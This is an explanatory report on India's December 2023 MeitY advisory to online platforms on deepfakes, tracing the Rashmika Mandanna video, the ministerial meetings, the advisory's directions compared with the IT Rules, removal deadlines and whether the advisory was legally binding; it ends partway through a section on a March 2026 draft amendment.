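# India's December 2023 advisory to online platforms on deepfakes

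## The deepfake videos of November 2023 and the meetings with platforms

On 26 December 2023, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) sent an advisory on deepfakes and misinformation to all online intermediaries, the services that carry other people's content. The ministry told them to inform users clearly about the content Indian rules prohibit, and warned that platforms that failed to comply could lose their protection from liability for what users post. In the seven weeks before the advisory, faked images of film actors spread online, the prime minister warned of a crisis, and two ministers called technology companies to meetings.

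A deepfake is video, image or audio made or altered with AI so that a person seems to do or say something they did not. The law firm Freshfields, in *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026), gives the core of the legal definition of an intermediary: a person who receives or stores information on behalf of another. This includes social networks, video sites and messaging apps.

Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act) gives intermediaries a safe harbour, which means they are not legally liable for their users' content if they meet certain conditions. Under the Act, MeitY wrote the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021 (the IT Rules), which set out the due diligence duties an intermediary must perform to keep this protection. Rule 3(1)(b) lists the kinds of content that intermediaries must make reasonable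 efforts to keep users from posting. In *Misuse of Advance Technologies* (2024), an answer to parliament, MeitY counted eleven kinds, including misinformation and impersonation, and classed deepfakes as misinformation powered by AI. An advisory ranks below both the Act and the Rules. It is a letter stating what a ministry expects, and the ministry can send one without following the procedure for making a law or a rule.

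### The videos

On 9 October 2023 Zara Patel, a British-Indian influencer with more than 400,000 followers on Instagram, posted a video of herself in a lift. Someone then put the face of the film actress Rashmika Mandanna on Patel's body. The fact-checking site Alt News noted in *AI deepfake video of actress Rashmika Mandanna goes viral* (2023) that the first frames reveal the fake, because the woman entering the lift has another face, which changes into Mandanna's a moment later.

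A Mandanna fan account posted the fake video on Instagram in mid-October. Alt News dates the post to 13 October, while The Quint's *Rashmika Mandanna Deepfake Row* dates it to 18 October. Both report about 8.2 million views, and a copy on a Facebook fan page drew another 4.6 million before it came down. The Quint's reporters found that the Instagram account had spent two years reposting paparazzi clips, and that after this success it posted at least six more videos with Mandanna's face on other women's bodies. One of these came from a network of fan pages whose administrator also ran a website selling a face-swapping course, at first for 9,999 rupees and soon for about 1,039. The administrator told The Quint that the motive was money, but that the course had earned nothing because the same lessons were free on YouTube.

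The fake had circulated for about three weeks before the public objected. On 5 November a fact-check spread on X, and the actor Amitabh Bachchan, who had appeared in a film with Mandanna, replied that there was a strong case for legal action. The next day Mandanna wrote that she was hurt and frightened, and could not imagine how she would have coped if it had happened when she was at school or college. Patel said she had played no part in the fake. She told Chopra, in *'Didn't Know Who Rashmika Mandanna Was'*, that she had tried to report it to Instagram but found no category for deepfakes, so she tried "fraud" instead. Meanwhile, she said, other users were reporting her own account. Delhi Police later arrested the video's maker, according to the OECD's *Rashmika Mandanna speaks out against viral deepfake video* (2024).

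Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state (a junior minister) at MeitY, responded on 6 November. As Alt News recorded, he wrote on X that the IT Rules already required platforms to keep misinformation off their services and to remove it once a user or the government reported it. If a platform did not, he wrote, the person harmed could take it to court. He did not ask for a new law. The government later moved away from this position, then returned to it in December.

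More fakes of actresses followed. On 7 November NDTV (2023) reported on an altered still from Katrina Kaif's forthcoming film *Tiger 3*. The original showed her in a towel, fighting a stuntwoman; the altered version showed her in a low-cut white top and matching bottoms. In mid-November a video circulated that appeared to show the actress Kajol changing her clothes. Another woman's face is briefly visible in it, and fact-checkers at BOOM used a screenshot of that moment to find the source, a clip that an influencer had uploaded to TikTok on 5 June in the "Get Ready With Me" genre, in which people film themselves dressing. Like the Mandanna video, the fake put a famous actress's face on the body of a woman who was not famous. It was on Facebook, X and YouTube and had thousands of views, far fewer than the Mandanna video. BOOM withheld the influencer's name because the fake involved non-consensual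 imagery.

On 17 November Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke about deepfakes to journalists at a Diwali gathering at his party's headquarters. According to a PTI news agency report, published in Daily Excelsior as *Modi says deepfakes can trigger big crisis*, he warned that deepfakes could stoke discontent in a diverse society where many people have no way to check what they see. He asked the media to educate the public. He also said he had suggested to people from ChatGPT that deepfakes should carry a disclosure, like the health warning on cigarettes. He cited a video of himself dancing the garba, a Gujarati folk dance, which he said he had not done since his schooldays.

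That video was almost certainly not a deepfake. Eight days before the speech, Hazel Gandhi's fact-check *Video of Narendra Modi Lookalike Viral As PM Doing Garba* (2023) showed that a clip circulating under Modi's name was of Vikas Mahante, a Modi lookalike who had been chief guest at a Diwali event in Harrow, England, on 4 and 5 November. The background and the guests' clothes matched Mahante's own footage, and Mahante confirmed that he was the dancer. Modi did not say which clip he meant, but Naik's *PM doppelganger says it's him in garba clip* (2023), in the *Hindustan Times*, linked his remarks to this one and quoted him as calling himself the victim of a deepfake. The error matters for the choice of remedy because software that looks for traces of AI would find nothing in genuine footage of a lookalike, and a rule confined to AI-made content would not cover it, though a general rule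 against misinformation might.

Modi raised deepfakes again on 22 November at a virtual G20 summit, where he called on other leaders to work together on regulating AI.

### The advisories of February and 7 November

MeitY had written to platforms about deepfakes well before the Mandanna video. In February 2023, after warnings from several agencies, including some in the Ministry of Home Affairs, it asked companies such as Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp to take down deepfake imagery quickly after a complaint, Inc42 reported in *Govt Asks Twitter, Facebook, Other Social Media Firms To Take Steps*. The ministry also planned to invite the companies to discuss ways of restricting such material. A few weeks later, a minister said the letter had drawn platforms' attention to their due diligence and to the protection they would lose if they neglected it, as quoted in Millennium Post's *Rules on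 AI cast specific obligation on intermediaries for safeguarding* (2023).

The second advisory went out on 7 November, two days after the outcry began, to "significant social media intermediaries", the IT Rules' term for the largest social platforms. The official release, published by Odisha News Times as *Union Government issues advisory to social media intermediaries to identify misinformation* (2023), asked them to make reasonable efforts to identify deepfakes, act on them within the deadlines in the IT Rules, and keep users from hosting them. A platform that failed to do so risked losing its safe harbour. Chandrasekhar called this the second advisory in six months, although Outlook Business, in *Centre sends out advisory to social media intermediaries over deepfakes*, identified the earlier one as the February letter, sent about nine months before.

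This advisory also cited section 66D of the IT Act, as ThePrint noted in *Govt cracks down on deepfakes after viral Rashmika Mandanna 'video'*. The section makes it an offence to use a computer to cheat by personation, or pretending to be someone else, with a penalty of up to three years in prison and a fine of up to 100,000 rupees. The offender is the person who cheats, so citing the section reminded platforms that the law already covered some people who make fakes. It applies more clearly to a fraudster who poses as a relative than to a fan page that posts a face-swap to win views, which has not obviously cheated anyone.

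Chandrasekhar urged victims to file a first information report, the document with which Indian police open a criminal case. On the same day, the opposition Congress party wrote to Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister in charge of MeitY, to demand a comprehensive legal framework for deepfakes, according to IANS's *Rashmika deepfake video*.

### The meetings of 23 and 24 November

Vaishnaw seemed ready to supply one. On 23 November he met social media companies, academics and industry bodies, among them Nasscom, the trade association of India's technology industry. Storyboard18's *Deepfakes threat* (2023) also lists professors of AI among those present. The official statement, reprinted as India Education Diary's *Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Engages Stakeholders on Deepfake Concerns* (2023), set out four areas of work:

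- detection of deepfakes, both before and after a user posts them;
- prevention of their spread;
- reporting, with a quick way for users to complain and get redress;
- awareness among the public.

The participants agreed to work together and to draw up a list of actions under each heading within ten days. They were to settle the plan at another meeting in the first week of December. Separately, MeitY would immediately begin assessing and drafting "necessary regulations" and invite public comment through MyGov, the government's consultation website.

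Vaishnaw told reporters that he hoped to finish the draft within a few weeks and intended to hold both the creators of deepfakes and the platforms accountable, according to a report from *The Statesman* that Asia News Network published as *New regulation to tackle deepfake soon, platforms to be held accountable* (2023). The Tribune's *Centre gives 7-day deadline to social media platforms to address deepfakes* also quotes him as saying that the companies understood that deepfakes "are not free speech" and accepted the need for regulation.

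The next day Chandrasekhar held a meeting of his own under the name Digital India Dialogues, MeitY's series of consultations with industry. He came out of it with a different message. The official statement, in India Education Diary's *Minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar Hosts Digital India Dialogues with Digital Intermediaries*, has all the platforms agreeing on two points. They accepted that current laws and rules already enabled them to deal with deepfakes "conclusively". And they undertook to make sure within seven days that their terms of use expressly forbade the eleven types of content in the IT Rules. (Chandrasekhar himself spoke of twelve that day; eleven is the figure in the official statement and in the ministry's later answer to parliament.)

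He told reporters that a future law was certainly required because the IT Act was 23 years old, according to Lokmat Times in *Platforms must align terms of use with 12 area prohibited* (2023). In the meantime, he said, he would follow up the platforms' promise with an advisory and a directive. This was the first public sign of the document that MeitY sent on 26 December.

*India warns Facebook, YouTube to enforce rules to deter deepfakes*, a Reuters report published by BusinessWorld, gives a less harmonious account of the same meeting, based on two people with knowledge of the closed-door discussion. Chandrasekhar complained that many companies had not updated their terms of use to match rules from 2022. He wanted them to remind users of the prohibitions at every login or through other regular notices, and threatened to issue directions if they refused. One of the two sources said he called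 the demand "non-negotiable". Facebook did not answer Reuters' questions. Google, which owns YouTube, replied that it was committed to developing AI responsibly and had robust policies for removing harmful content. The claim that every platform agreed comes from the government, and because the companies were threatened with an order, their agreement is weak evidence of what they thought of the rules.

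Chandrasekhar also announced that MeitY would soon appoint a "Rule 7 officer". Under Rule 7 of the IT Rules, an intermediary that does not observe the rules loses its safe harbour and can be punished under any applicable law, including the Indian Penal Code, then the country's main criminal statute. The rule does not create such a post, but the officer was to oversee its use. MeitY would also build a website where people could report violations by platforms, and would help users file police reports. Platforms would have a strong reason to identify their users because, as Analytics India Magazine explained in *India Cracks Down on Deepfakes*, the first report would name the intermediary, and if the intermediary disclosed where the content had come from, the police would open a case against the person who had posted it.

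### From new regulation to a reminder

The seven days ran out on 1 December. On 5 December, in the week Vaishnaw had set aside for settling the four-part plan, Chandrasekhar called the platforms back for a second session of the Digital India Dialogues. Reports of the session focus on compliance with the existing rules. Government sources told PTI that some platforms had complied and that the slow ones would get more time (*Govt meets companies over deepfake issue*, The Arunachal Times). Other officials told the broadcaster CNBC-TV18, in an account carried by Storyboard18, that the extension was seven days and that only some of the companies had put in place alerts warning users against deepfakes. Neither report names the slow platforms.

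When they granted the extension, the officials warned the companies that each of the eleven harms in the IT Rules corresponded to an offence in existing criminal law, so a deepfake, for instance, could lead to prosecution for forgery. They also said the government would decide within a week whether advisories were enough or whether it had to amend the rules. Chandrasekhar was more upbeat in a post on X, which ThePrint quoted. He wrote that many platforms were responding, that advisories to ensure full compliance would follow in two days, and that amended IT Rules were also under consideration. Twelve days earlier Vaishnaw had described a new regulation as urgent, but neither account now went further than a possible amendment to MeitY's existing rules.

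On 8 December, the ministry replied to Vandana Chavan, a member of the upper house of Parliament, who had asked whether the present laws were exhaustive and whether the government planned stricter ones for users and intermediaries. The reply, MeitY's *Protection Against Deepfake Video Crimes* (2023), covered section 66D, the rule against impersonation, the duty to remove such content after a complaint, Rule 7 and the advisories already sent. It did not mention a new regulation or the drafting that Vaishnaw had announced two weeks earlier.

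There was a reasonable case for relying on existing rules. The IT Rules already covered impersonation and misinformation, and MeitY could press platforms to comply immediately, whereas a new regulation would take time and require a definition of a deepfake and a public consultation. The companies probably also preferred existing rules to unknown ones. But the Mandanna video had exposed problems that restating the rules would not necessarily solve. It had drawn millions of views before the outcry, and a duty to remove content after a complaint applies only once someone complains. Patel did complain, but could not find a reporting option that fit.

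Chandrasekhar had promised the advisories within two days, but they took three weeks. MeitY issued the document on 26 December, and the official release, carried in CRN India's *MeitY issues advisory to all intermediaries to comply with existing IT rules*, presented it as the culmination of his meetings with the platforms. The advisory put in writing the demand for reminders at login, which Reuters had reported from the closed session of 24 November. JURIST observed in *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms* (2023) that Vaishnaw's regulation had not appeared even in draft, and the ministry declined to release the full text of the advisory. A PTI story, which ran as Rediff Money's *Deepfake Crackdown* (2023), reported that the ministry would watch how platforms behaved over the coming weeks and then decide whether the rules needed further amendment.

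## What the advisory told platforms to do

Nearly every direction in the advisory refers to Rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules, so much of what MeitY asked for was already law. The biggest addition was a demand that platforms remind users what content is prohibited every time they log in or post.

### The eleven kinds of prohibited content

MeitY had last amended the rule on 6 April 2023. The consolidated text of that date, MeitY's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* (2021), lists content that:

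1. belongs to someone else, where the user has no right to it;
2. is obscene, pornographic or paedophilic, invades another person's privacy (including bodily privacy), insults or harasses on the basis of gender, is racially or ethnically objectionable, encourages money laundering or gambling, is an online game that harms users, or promotes enmity between religious or caste groups in order to incite violence;
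3. is harmful to children;
4. infringes a patent, trademark, copyright or similar right;
5. misleads the recipient about the origin of a message, or knowingly and intentionally spreads misinformation (including anything about the central government's business that an official fact-check unit identifies as false);
6. impersonates another person;
7. threatens India's unity, security, foreign relations or public order, incites serious offences, obstructs their investigation or insults another nation;
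8. contains a virus or other malicious code;
9. is an online game that nobody has verified as permissible;
10. advertises such a game or a service that offers it;
11. violates any other law.

The list does not mention deepfakes or AI. A duty to label synthetic content began only on 20 February 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). MeitY's *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024), an answer to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, places deepfakes under items 5 (misinformation) and 6 (impersonation). Many also fall under item 2. A video that appears to show an actress undressing, like the Kajol fake, can be both obscene and an invasion of bodily privacy.

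Item 6 does not require intent, so a face-swap made as a joke could count as impersonation. Item 5's misinformation clause applies only to someone who spreads a falsehood "knowingly and intentionally", which leaves out a person who forwards a fake believing it is real. MeitY's *Action Against Deepfakes* (2024), an answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house, says deepfakes may be misinformation made or modified with AI "to dishonestly or fraudulently deceive" the recipient. That description is not in the rules, and a platform that followed it would have to judge the maker's motives.

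The consolidated rules listed eleven areas by November, not the twelve that Lokmat Times quoted Chandrasekhar as counting that month. The 2021 list had ten items. An amendment in October 2022 cut it to nine, and another in April 2023 added two, on unverified games and their advertising.

MeitY also gave an outdated account of the rules in its answer to parliament on 8 December 2023, two weeks after Chandrasekhar had complained that the companies' terms of use were out of date. It cited the ban on impersonation as Rule 3(1)(b)(vii), the clause's number in 2021, but the clause had been renumbered (vi) in October 2022. The answer also described the old version of the duty, under which platforms only had to tell users not to post such content.

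Under the 2021 text, a platform complied with Rule 3(1)(b) if its terms told users what not to post. In October 2022, MeitY amended the rule to require platforms to make "reasonable efforts" to cause users not to post such material. The government said the obligation should not be "a mere formality", according to Vikaspedia's *Government notifies amendments to the Information Technology Rules 2021*. In April 2023, the ministry also required platforms to make reasonable efforts not to host prohibited material themselves.

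The rules do not define "reasonable efforts". A platform could cite its filters, its moderators or its speed in answering complaints, and the ministry could still find these inadequate. The 2022 amendment removed the words "defamatory" and "libellous" from item 2, so someone whose reputation is damaged by a deepfake has to rely on another item in the list or go to court.

### How the text became public

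MeitY at first released only a press release quoting two passages of the advisory, not the full text. Its next letter to platforms, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), dated 1 March 2024, identified the December letter by its reference number, 2(4)/2023-CyberLaws-2, and enclosed a copy as Annexure A. A copy of the March letter on Google Docs lists the annexure but does not include it.

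The ministry summarised the December letter most fully in its answer to the Rajya Sabha on 9 February 2024, which lists nine points. It had given the Lok Sabha an almost identical list two days earlier. The directions discussed below come from these two answers, and some of the exact wording comes from the press release and a news agency report. Both answers introduce the directions with "inter-alia" (among other things), so the letter may have contained more.

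### The directions compared with the rules

The summary's first instruction to platforms is to ensure that users do not violate Rule 3(1)(b). This is stronger than the rule itself, which requires only reasonable efforts. The press release also uses "reasonable efforts", so "ensure" may be the summary's wording and not the letter's.

The advisory called for much more frequent reminders than the rules required. Rule 3(1)(f) required a platform to inform users of its terms and privacy policy, or of changes to them, at least once a year. The advisory called for platforms to tell users what content was prohibited when they first registered and then "at every instance of login and while uploading/sharing information onto the platform", as quoted in Vikaspedia's copy of the press release. Someone who logs in once and posts twice a day would see the notice 1,095 times a year. The rule allowed a platform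 to send that many notices, but one a year was enough to comply.

The summaries given to parliament mention reminders at login but not at upload. This matters because people who use a phone app often stay logged in for months and might seldom see a notice that appears only at login. A notice at upload would reach them just before they post. Read literally, though, an upload requirement would attach a legal warning to every message on a messaging app. An official statement in Lokmat Times' *Centre issues advisory to social media intermediaries with focus on curbing deepfakes* (2023) described the advisory's contents as "agreed to" procedures, although one of Reuters' sources had heard Chandrasekhar call the login reminder non-negotiable at the November meeting.

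Platforms also had to inform users of the criminal penalties they might face for breaching Rule 3(1)(b). Rule 3(1)(c) already required platforms to warn users, at least once a year, that they could have their content removed or their accounts closed for breaking a platform's terms. The advisory extended the warning to prosecution under the Indian Penal Code, the IT Act and other laws. For a deepfake, the notice might mention section 66D of the IT Act, on cheating by personation, or the Penal Code's offence of forgery. An accurate notice would be hard to fit on a login screen because the eleven items in Rule 3(1)(b) correspond to many different offences, and some of the wording, such as "racially or ethnically objectionable", is broader than any single crime.

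Platforms also had to highlight in their terms of service that they are obliged to report legal violations to law enforcement. The IT Rules contain no general duty to do so. Rule 3(1)(j) requires a platform to give information or assistance to an authorised agency, but only after a written order, and Rule 3(1)(l) requires it to report cyber security incidents to the government's computer emergency team. The advisory refers to obligations "under the relevant Indian laws applicable to the context", so the cautious reading is that platforms had to publicise whatever reporting duties other laws gave them. If the ministry meant that platforms should report every violation they found, it was asking them to take on a large new duty.

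The advisory told platforms to identify and remove misinformation and impersonation, including deepfakes. The press release presents this as the purpose of Rule 3(1)(b), and the rule's phrase "reasonable efforts" can be read that way. But the IT Rules' express provision on searching for content was much narrower. Under Rule 4(4), only the largest social platforms had to "endeavour" to use automated tools, and only to find depictions of rape or child sexual abuse and exact copies of content already taken down after a court order or government notice. A new deepfake of an actress would be covered only if it depicted one of those crimes. A cropped copy of a fake that a court had ordered down might not count as "exactly identical" to the original.

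MeitY's language on detection had also hardened. In the answer of 8 December, the ministry said its earlier advisories had told platforms that they "may" put in place technology to identify prohibited content. In the February summaries, platforms "should" identify and remove it. The summaries omit Rule 4(4)'s safeguards for automated tools, which include human oversight, regular review for accuracy and bias, and regard for free speech and privacy. Under Rule 4(8), however, a large social platform that removes prohibited content on its own initiative must first notify the person who posted it and explain why, and must give that person a chance to dispute the decision. Under Rule 3(1)(d), voluntarily removing prohibited content does not breach the conditions of the platform's safe harbour.

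The advisory called for an easy way to report violations, including from inside the app. The rules already required every platform to display the name of its grievance officer and a way to complain, on the home page or one step from it, and to have a mechanism for complaints about intimate images and impersonation. In-app reporting was a modest but practical addition. The summary does not mention a separate category for deepfakes, which Zara Patel had looked for on Instagram, so a platform could have added a general reporting button without solving her problem.

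The advisory's instruction to obey the Grievance Appellate Committee repeats existing law almost word for word. The government appoints this committee to hear appeals from users who are unhappy with a platform's decision or have not received one in time. It has a chairperson and two full-time members, and two of the three must be independent. Rule 3A(7) already required platforms to comply with the committee's orders and publish a report saying they had done so. The advisory added only that they must meet the timeline set in each order.

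The direction on advertising has little to do with deepfakes. The advisory told platforms to take "additional measures" against advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps that could scam or mislead users, and made the consequences the platforms' "sole responsibility", according to a report by the news agency IANS in The Morung Express (2023). Chandrasekhar said the following day that the government was cracking down on fraudulent loan apps. In October MeitY had discussed illegal betting apps with the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, and proposed stricter identity checks to make rogue loan apps easier to trace.

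The advisory's instructions on betting apps mostly repeated the rules, which already covered gambling and advertisements for online games that were not permissible. The rules' list of prohibited content does not include loan apps. A platform could already treat an advertisement for a fraudulent loan app as misinformation or as a violation of another law, but the advisory added a duty to take additional measures against such advertisements.

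The summary ends with a warning that non-compliant platforms will lose their exemption from liability. Rule 7 already removed the exemption from platforms that failed to observe the rules, but it does not mention advisories. The Lok Sabha answer describes the loss as automatic, which is hard to reconcile with a proviso in Rule 4(1)(a) that bars anyone from imposing liability on a large social platform before it has had a chance to be heard. A platform that ignored a complaint about a deepfake risked its exemption under the rules themselves, but one that sent yearly reminders instead of daily ones risked it only if the advisory had legal force of its own.

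### When a platform had to remove a fake

The advisory set no new removal deadlines, at least according to the ministry's summaries. It relied on the rules, which contained several deadlines in 2023. Suppose a woman reports a fake video of herself to a large social platform at 9:00 on Monday. An investigating agency sends the platform a written order at 10:00 on Tuesday, asking who uploaded the video, and a court order to remove it arrives at 14:00 on Wednesday.

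| Time limit | What starts the clock | Start in the example | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours, Rule 3(2)(b) | A complaint from the person shown, or someone acting for them, about nudity, sexual content or impersonation | 9:00 Monday | 9:00 Tuesday |
| 72 hours, Rule 3(2)(a) | A request from any user to remove most kinds of content listed in Rule 3(1)(b) | 9:00 Monday | 9:00 Thursday |
| 72 hours, Rule 3(1)(j) | A written order from an authorised agency for information or assistance | 10:00 Tuesday | 10:00 Friday |
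| 36 hours, Rule 3(1)(d) | A court order or a notice from the government or its authorised agency | 14:00 Wednesday | 2:00 Friday |

The woman's own complaint triggers the shortest deadline. Rule 3(2)(b) expressly includes "artificially morphed images" and applies to content that is of this kind on its face, so the platform does not have to establish how someone made the video. It must take "all reasonable and practicable measures" to remove the video or block access to it by Tuesday morning. If it does, the video will already be down by the time of Wednesday's court order. The platform must still keep a copy and the related records for 180 days in case investigators need them.

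If a stranger had reported the same video as misinformation, the platform would have had until Thursday to resolve the complaint. The 72-hour rule would also have given it more freedom, because it could have done so by deciding that the video did not break the rules.

The deadline also depends on the grounds of the complaint. The 72-hour limit doesn't cover complaints that content belongs to someone else, infringes copyright or violates another law, for which platforms have 15 days. If Patel had complained only that the Mandanna fake used her video, the platform could have taken 15 days. A complaint about impersonation could have had a 24-hour deadline, but only if the platform accepted that a video of Patel's body with Mandanna's face was a morphed image of Patel too.

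In its answer to the Rajya Sabha, MeitY gave two different time limits for complaints from the person impersonated. One paragraph applies the 36-hour limit to these complaints as well as to court orders and government notices, while another gives them 24 hours. The text of Rule 3(1)(d) supports the 36-hour limit only for court orders and government notices, so the 24-hour limit is the right one for a victim. MeitY's inconsistency may explain why press reports disagreed about how long platforms had.

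If the platform had not acted by 9:00 on Tuesday, the woman could appeal to the Grievance Appellate Committee. The committee had to try to decide within 30 days, but the Mandanna video had circulated for less time than that before the public outcry.

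## Whether the advisory was legally binding

The IT Rules required platforms to remind users of the prohibited content once a year, while the advisory called for a reminder at every login. A platform that followed only the rules seems to have kept its safe harbour under the IT Act, because the Act lets the government attach conditions to that protection by making rules, and an advisory is not a rule. MeitY's advisory had a stronger legal basis where it repeated duties that the rules already imposed.

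### How a platform loses safe harbour

Four provisions connect a platform's conduct to its protection:

1. Section 79(1) of the IT Act frees an intermediary from liability for other people's content, subject to conditions.
2. Section 79(2) sets the main conditions. The platform must not start the transmission, choose who receives it or alter it, as Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) summarises them. It must also observe due diligence and any other guidelines the central government may "prescribe".
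3. Section 87 lets the government make rules to carry out the Act, including rules containing those guidelines. Under section 87(3) it must lay every such rule before both houses of Parliament.
4. Rule 7 of the IT Rules withdraws the protection of section 79(1) from an intermediary that fails to observe the rules.

Section 79(2) refers to guidelines that the government may "prescribe", and the Act defines "prescribed" as prescribed by rules. A guideline in a letter does not meet that definition, though MeitY might argue that the advisory is a guideline and that section 79(2) already obliges platforms to follow it.

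Section 79(3) separately removes the protection from a platform that conspires in or abets an unlawful act, or that fails to remove unlawful material quickly after gaining actual knowledge of it or being notified by the government.

A platform that loses safe harbour can be held liable under other laws, but Rule 7 itself sets no fine or prison term. Someone must still bring a case and prove it. In its answer to the Lok Sabha in February 2024, MeitY named section 469 of the Indian Penal Code, which punished forgery intended to harm a person's reputation. A fan page that made a face-swap video of an actress might have committed that offence. To convict the platform that hosted the video, a prosecutor would have to show that the company had abetted the forgery or otherwise shared in the crime. If the actress sued the platform for damages, she would have to prove a civil wrong, such as defamation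 or invasion of privacy, and the platform's part in it.

This also limits what MeitY could mean by saying that platforms would lose the exemption "automatically". Safe harbour is a defence that a platform raises when someone sues or prosecutes it, and the court decides whether the platform met the conditions. The ministry can tell the court that it did not, but the court does not have to agree.

Lawyers and journalists disagree about how much a platform stands to lose. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026), which covers a later proposal, describes platforms as exposed to liability for all the content on their systems.

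*CCG NLUD's Written Submission* (Sarkar, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), from the National Law University in Delhi, describes a narrower risk, in which a platform loses immunity only for the content at issue. Rule 7 does not expressly limit the loss to one item, but courts decide cases about particular posts, so the narrower description is probably closer to what a platform would face in practice.

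### Where the advisory went beyond the rules

MeitY maintained that it was enforcing existing law. On the day it issued the advisory, the ministry said the IT Rules already dealt comprehensively with deepfakes, as The Week (2023) reported. Its Lok Sabha answer is consistent with this, because it ties automatic loss of the exemption to breaking the due diligence and complaint-handling duties "under the IT Rules, 2021", rather than to ignoring the advisory. But the answer ends its list of directions with a warning that platforms would lose their exemption for "non-compliance", without making clear whether this means with the rules or with the advisory.

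Some of the advisory's directions repeated existing duties, so platforms had to follow them whether or not the advisory was binding. For example, Rule 3A(7) already required platforms to comply with the Grievance Appellate Committee's orders. Existing rules did not require the reminders at every login, or the "additional measures" against advertisements for illegal loan apps, at least where the advertisement did not already break a rule. To make these directions binding, MeitY needed some other source of power.

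The IT Rules provide for advisories only in Rule 13, which allows the government to issue guidance and advisories to publishers of news and films. The law firm JSA (2024) cited this rule when it questioned MeitY's authority for a March 2024 advisory on AI. But the December letter went to intermediaries, which the rules treat as a separate group from publishers.

MeitY's best argument is that "reasonable efforts" is vague, and the ministry that wrote the phrase is an obvious candidate to interpret it. It had already argued this way in its answer to the Rajya Sabha (2023) on 8 December, which presented some of what its earlier advisories asked for as part of the reasonable efforts platforms already owed. On this view, the December letter only explained an existing duty. A court might well treat the letter as evidence of what a careful platform would do, especially if most of the platform's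 competitors had complied, but it would be free to disagree. The argument also fits some of the letter's directions better than others. Telling users what they may not post is plausibly part of an effort to stop them posting it, but the rules separately set the frequency of such notices at once a year.

The government's conduct suggests it knew that an advisory has limited legal force. Chandrasekhar had warned that new IT rules would follow if platforms did not fully comply, according to Digital Watch's *Internet Freedom Foundation raises concerns over Indian IT Ministry’s deepfake advisory*. That threat would have been largely unnecessary if the letter already bound them. When the March 2024 advisory caused alarm, he and Vaishnaw confirmed that it was not binding and only encouraged voluntary compliance, as JSA recorded. Their statement concerned a different document, but the same reasoning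 applies to the December letter, because advisories are not binding rules under Indian law, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Ignoring the advisory was still risky. A platform that rejected MeitY's reading of "reasonable efforts" would find out whether it was right only after someone took it to court, where it could lose its protection from liability for the disputed content. Adding a notice to a login screen cost far less than a lawsuit, so a company could comply even if it thought the letter had no legal force.

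### Removing deepfakes without an order

The direction to identify and remove deepfakes raised a harder problem than the reminders because it touched on *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), a Supreme Court judgment about free speech. The court considered when a platform must take content down to keep its protection. It read "actual knowledge" in section 79(3)(b) to mean knowledge of a court order or of a notification from the government or its agency. In either case, the material had to fall within Article 19(2) of the Constitution, which lists the grounds on which the state may restrict speech. The court was concerned that companies such as Google and Facebook would otherwise have to judge which of millions of removal requests were legitimate.

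Article 19(2) lets the state restrict speech on grounds that include defamation, decency, public order and incitement to an offence, but not falsehood. An obscene fake of an actress would easily fall within it, and a fake speech meant to start a riot might too. The garba video that Modi apparently took for a deepfake misled people about who was dancing, but it is hard to name a ground on which the state could order its removal.

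In the advisory, the government asked platforms to find and remove misinformation and impersonation themselves. If a platform could lose its safe harbour for failing to do so, without a court order or government notice about a specific video, the direction would be hard to reconcile with *Shreya Singhal*. Sarkar and colleagues argue from the design of section 79 that a government communication that triggers removal should identify the offending content and go directly to the intermediary that hosts it. The December advisory went to every intermediary and described a category of content rather than specific items.

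MeitY's position can be defended in two ways. First, the advisory did not create the conflict with *Shreya Singhal*. The IT Rules already required platforms to remove content within 24 hours of certain complaints from victims, without court involvement, and to make reasonable efforts to keep prohibited content off their platforms, so an objection based on the judgment applies to the rules as well as the advisory. Second, the judgment never stopped platforms from removing content voluntarily, and Rule 3(1)(d) protects those that do. Both arguments have some force, but they support a request to remove deepfakes better than a threat to withdraw protection from platforms that miss them.

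A more recent ruling helps the government a little. On 24 September 2025, the Karnataka High Court dismissed a petition by X Corp, the owner of X, against Sahyog, a government portal through which officials send takedown notices under section 79(3)(b). The court reasoned that the 2015 judgment in *Shreya Singhal* had dealt with the 2011 rules and that platforms could not simply apply it to the 2021 rules. X said it would appeal. If higher courts adopt this reasoning, platforms will find it harder to use *Shreya Singhal* against removal duties in the current rules. But X's case concerned official notices about particular content, so it did not establish that a general letter could oblige every platform to search for deepfakes.

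The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), an Indian digital rights group, objected to the advisory in a January 2024 letter to MeitY. According to Digital Watch, the IFF warned of arbitrary censorship and of relying solely on automated tools to monitor content, complained that the government's plans for regulating deepfakes were unclear, and asked for extensive public consultation. Digital Watch mentions no reply from the ministry. The IFF's worry about automated tools was well founded, because the ministry's summaries of the advisory left out the IT Rules' safeguards for such tools.

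Meanwhile, part of the rule MeitY relied on was being challenged in the Bombay High Court. The comedian Kunal Kamra and others objected to words the ministry had added to Rule 3(1)(b)(v) in April 2023, which covered information about the central government's business that an official fact-check unit identified as fake, false or misleading. Two judges disagreed in January 2024, and on 20 September a third sided with the challengers, so the court struck down the addition. Sarkar and colleagues, who were still relying on the judgment in 2026, report that the court found that the fact-check provision exceeded the powers in section 87 and also faulted the government for not laying the amendment before Parliament.

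Deepfakes remained prohibited content after the *Kunal Kamra* ruling, because the court left in place the older part of the same clause, on knowingly and intentionally spreading misinformation, and the separate item on impersonation. MeitY had made the fact-check provision as a formal rule, and the court still held that it went too far. If the ministry tried to add a condition by a letter such as the advisory, it would have an even weaker claim to be acting under section 87.

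### The draft of 30 March 2026

On 30 March 2026 MeitY proposed to give its advisories the legal force they had lacked. *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026) sets out a draft Rule 3(4), under which an intermediary "shall comply with and give effect to" whatever the ministry issues by written order about the due diligence part of the rules. The draft names seven kinds of document, including advisories, directions and codes of practice. Compliance "shall form part of the due diligence obligations of the intermediary under section 79". An intermediary that ignored an advisory would then breach the rules, and Rule 7 would apply.

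The draft sets four limits. Each such document must:

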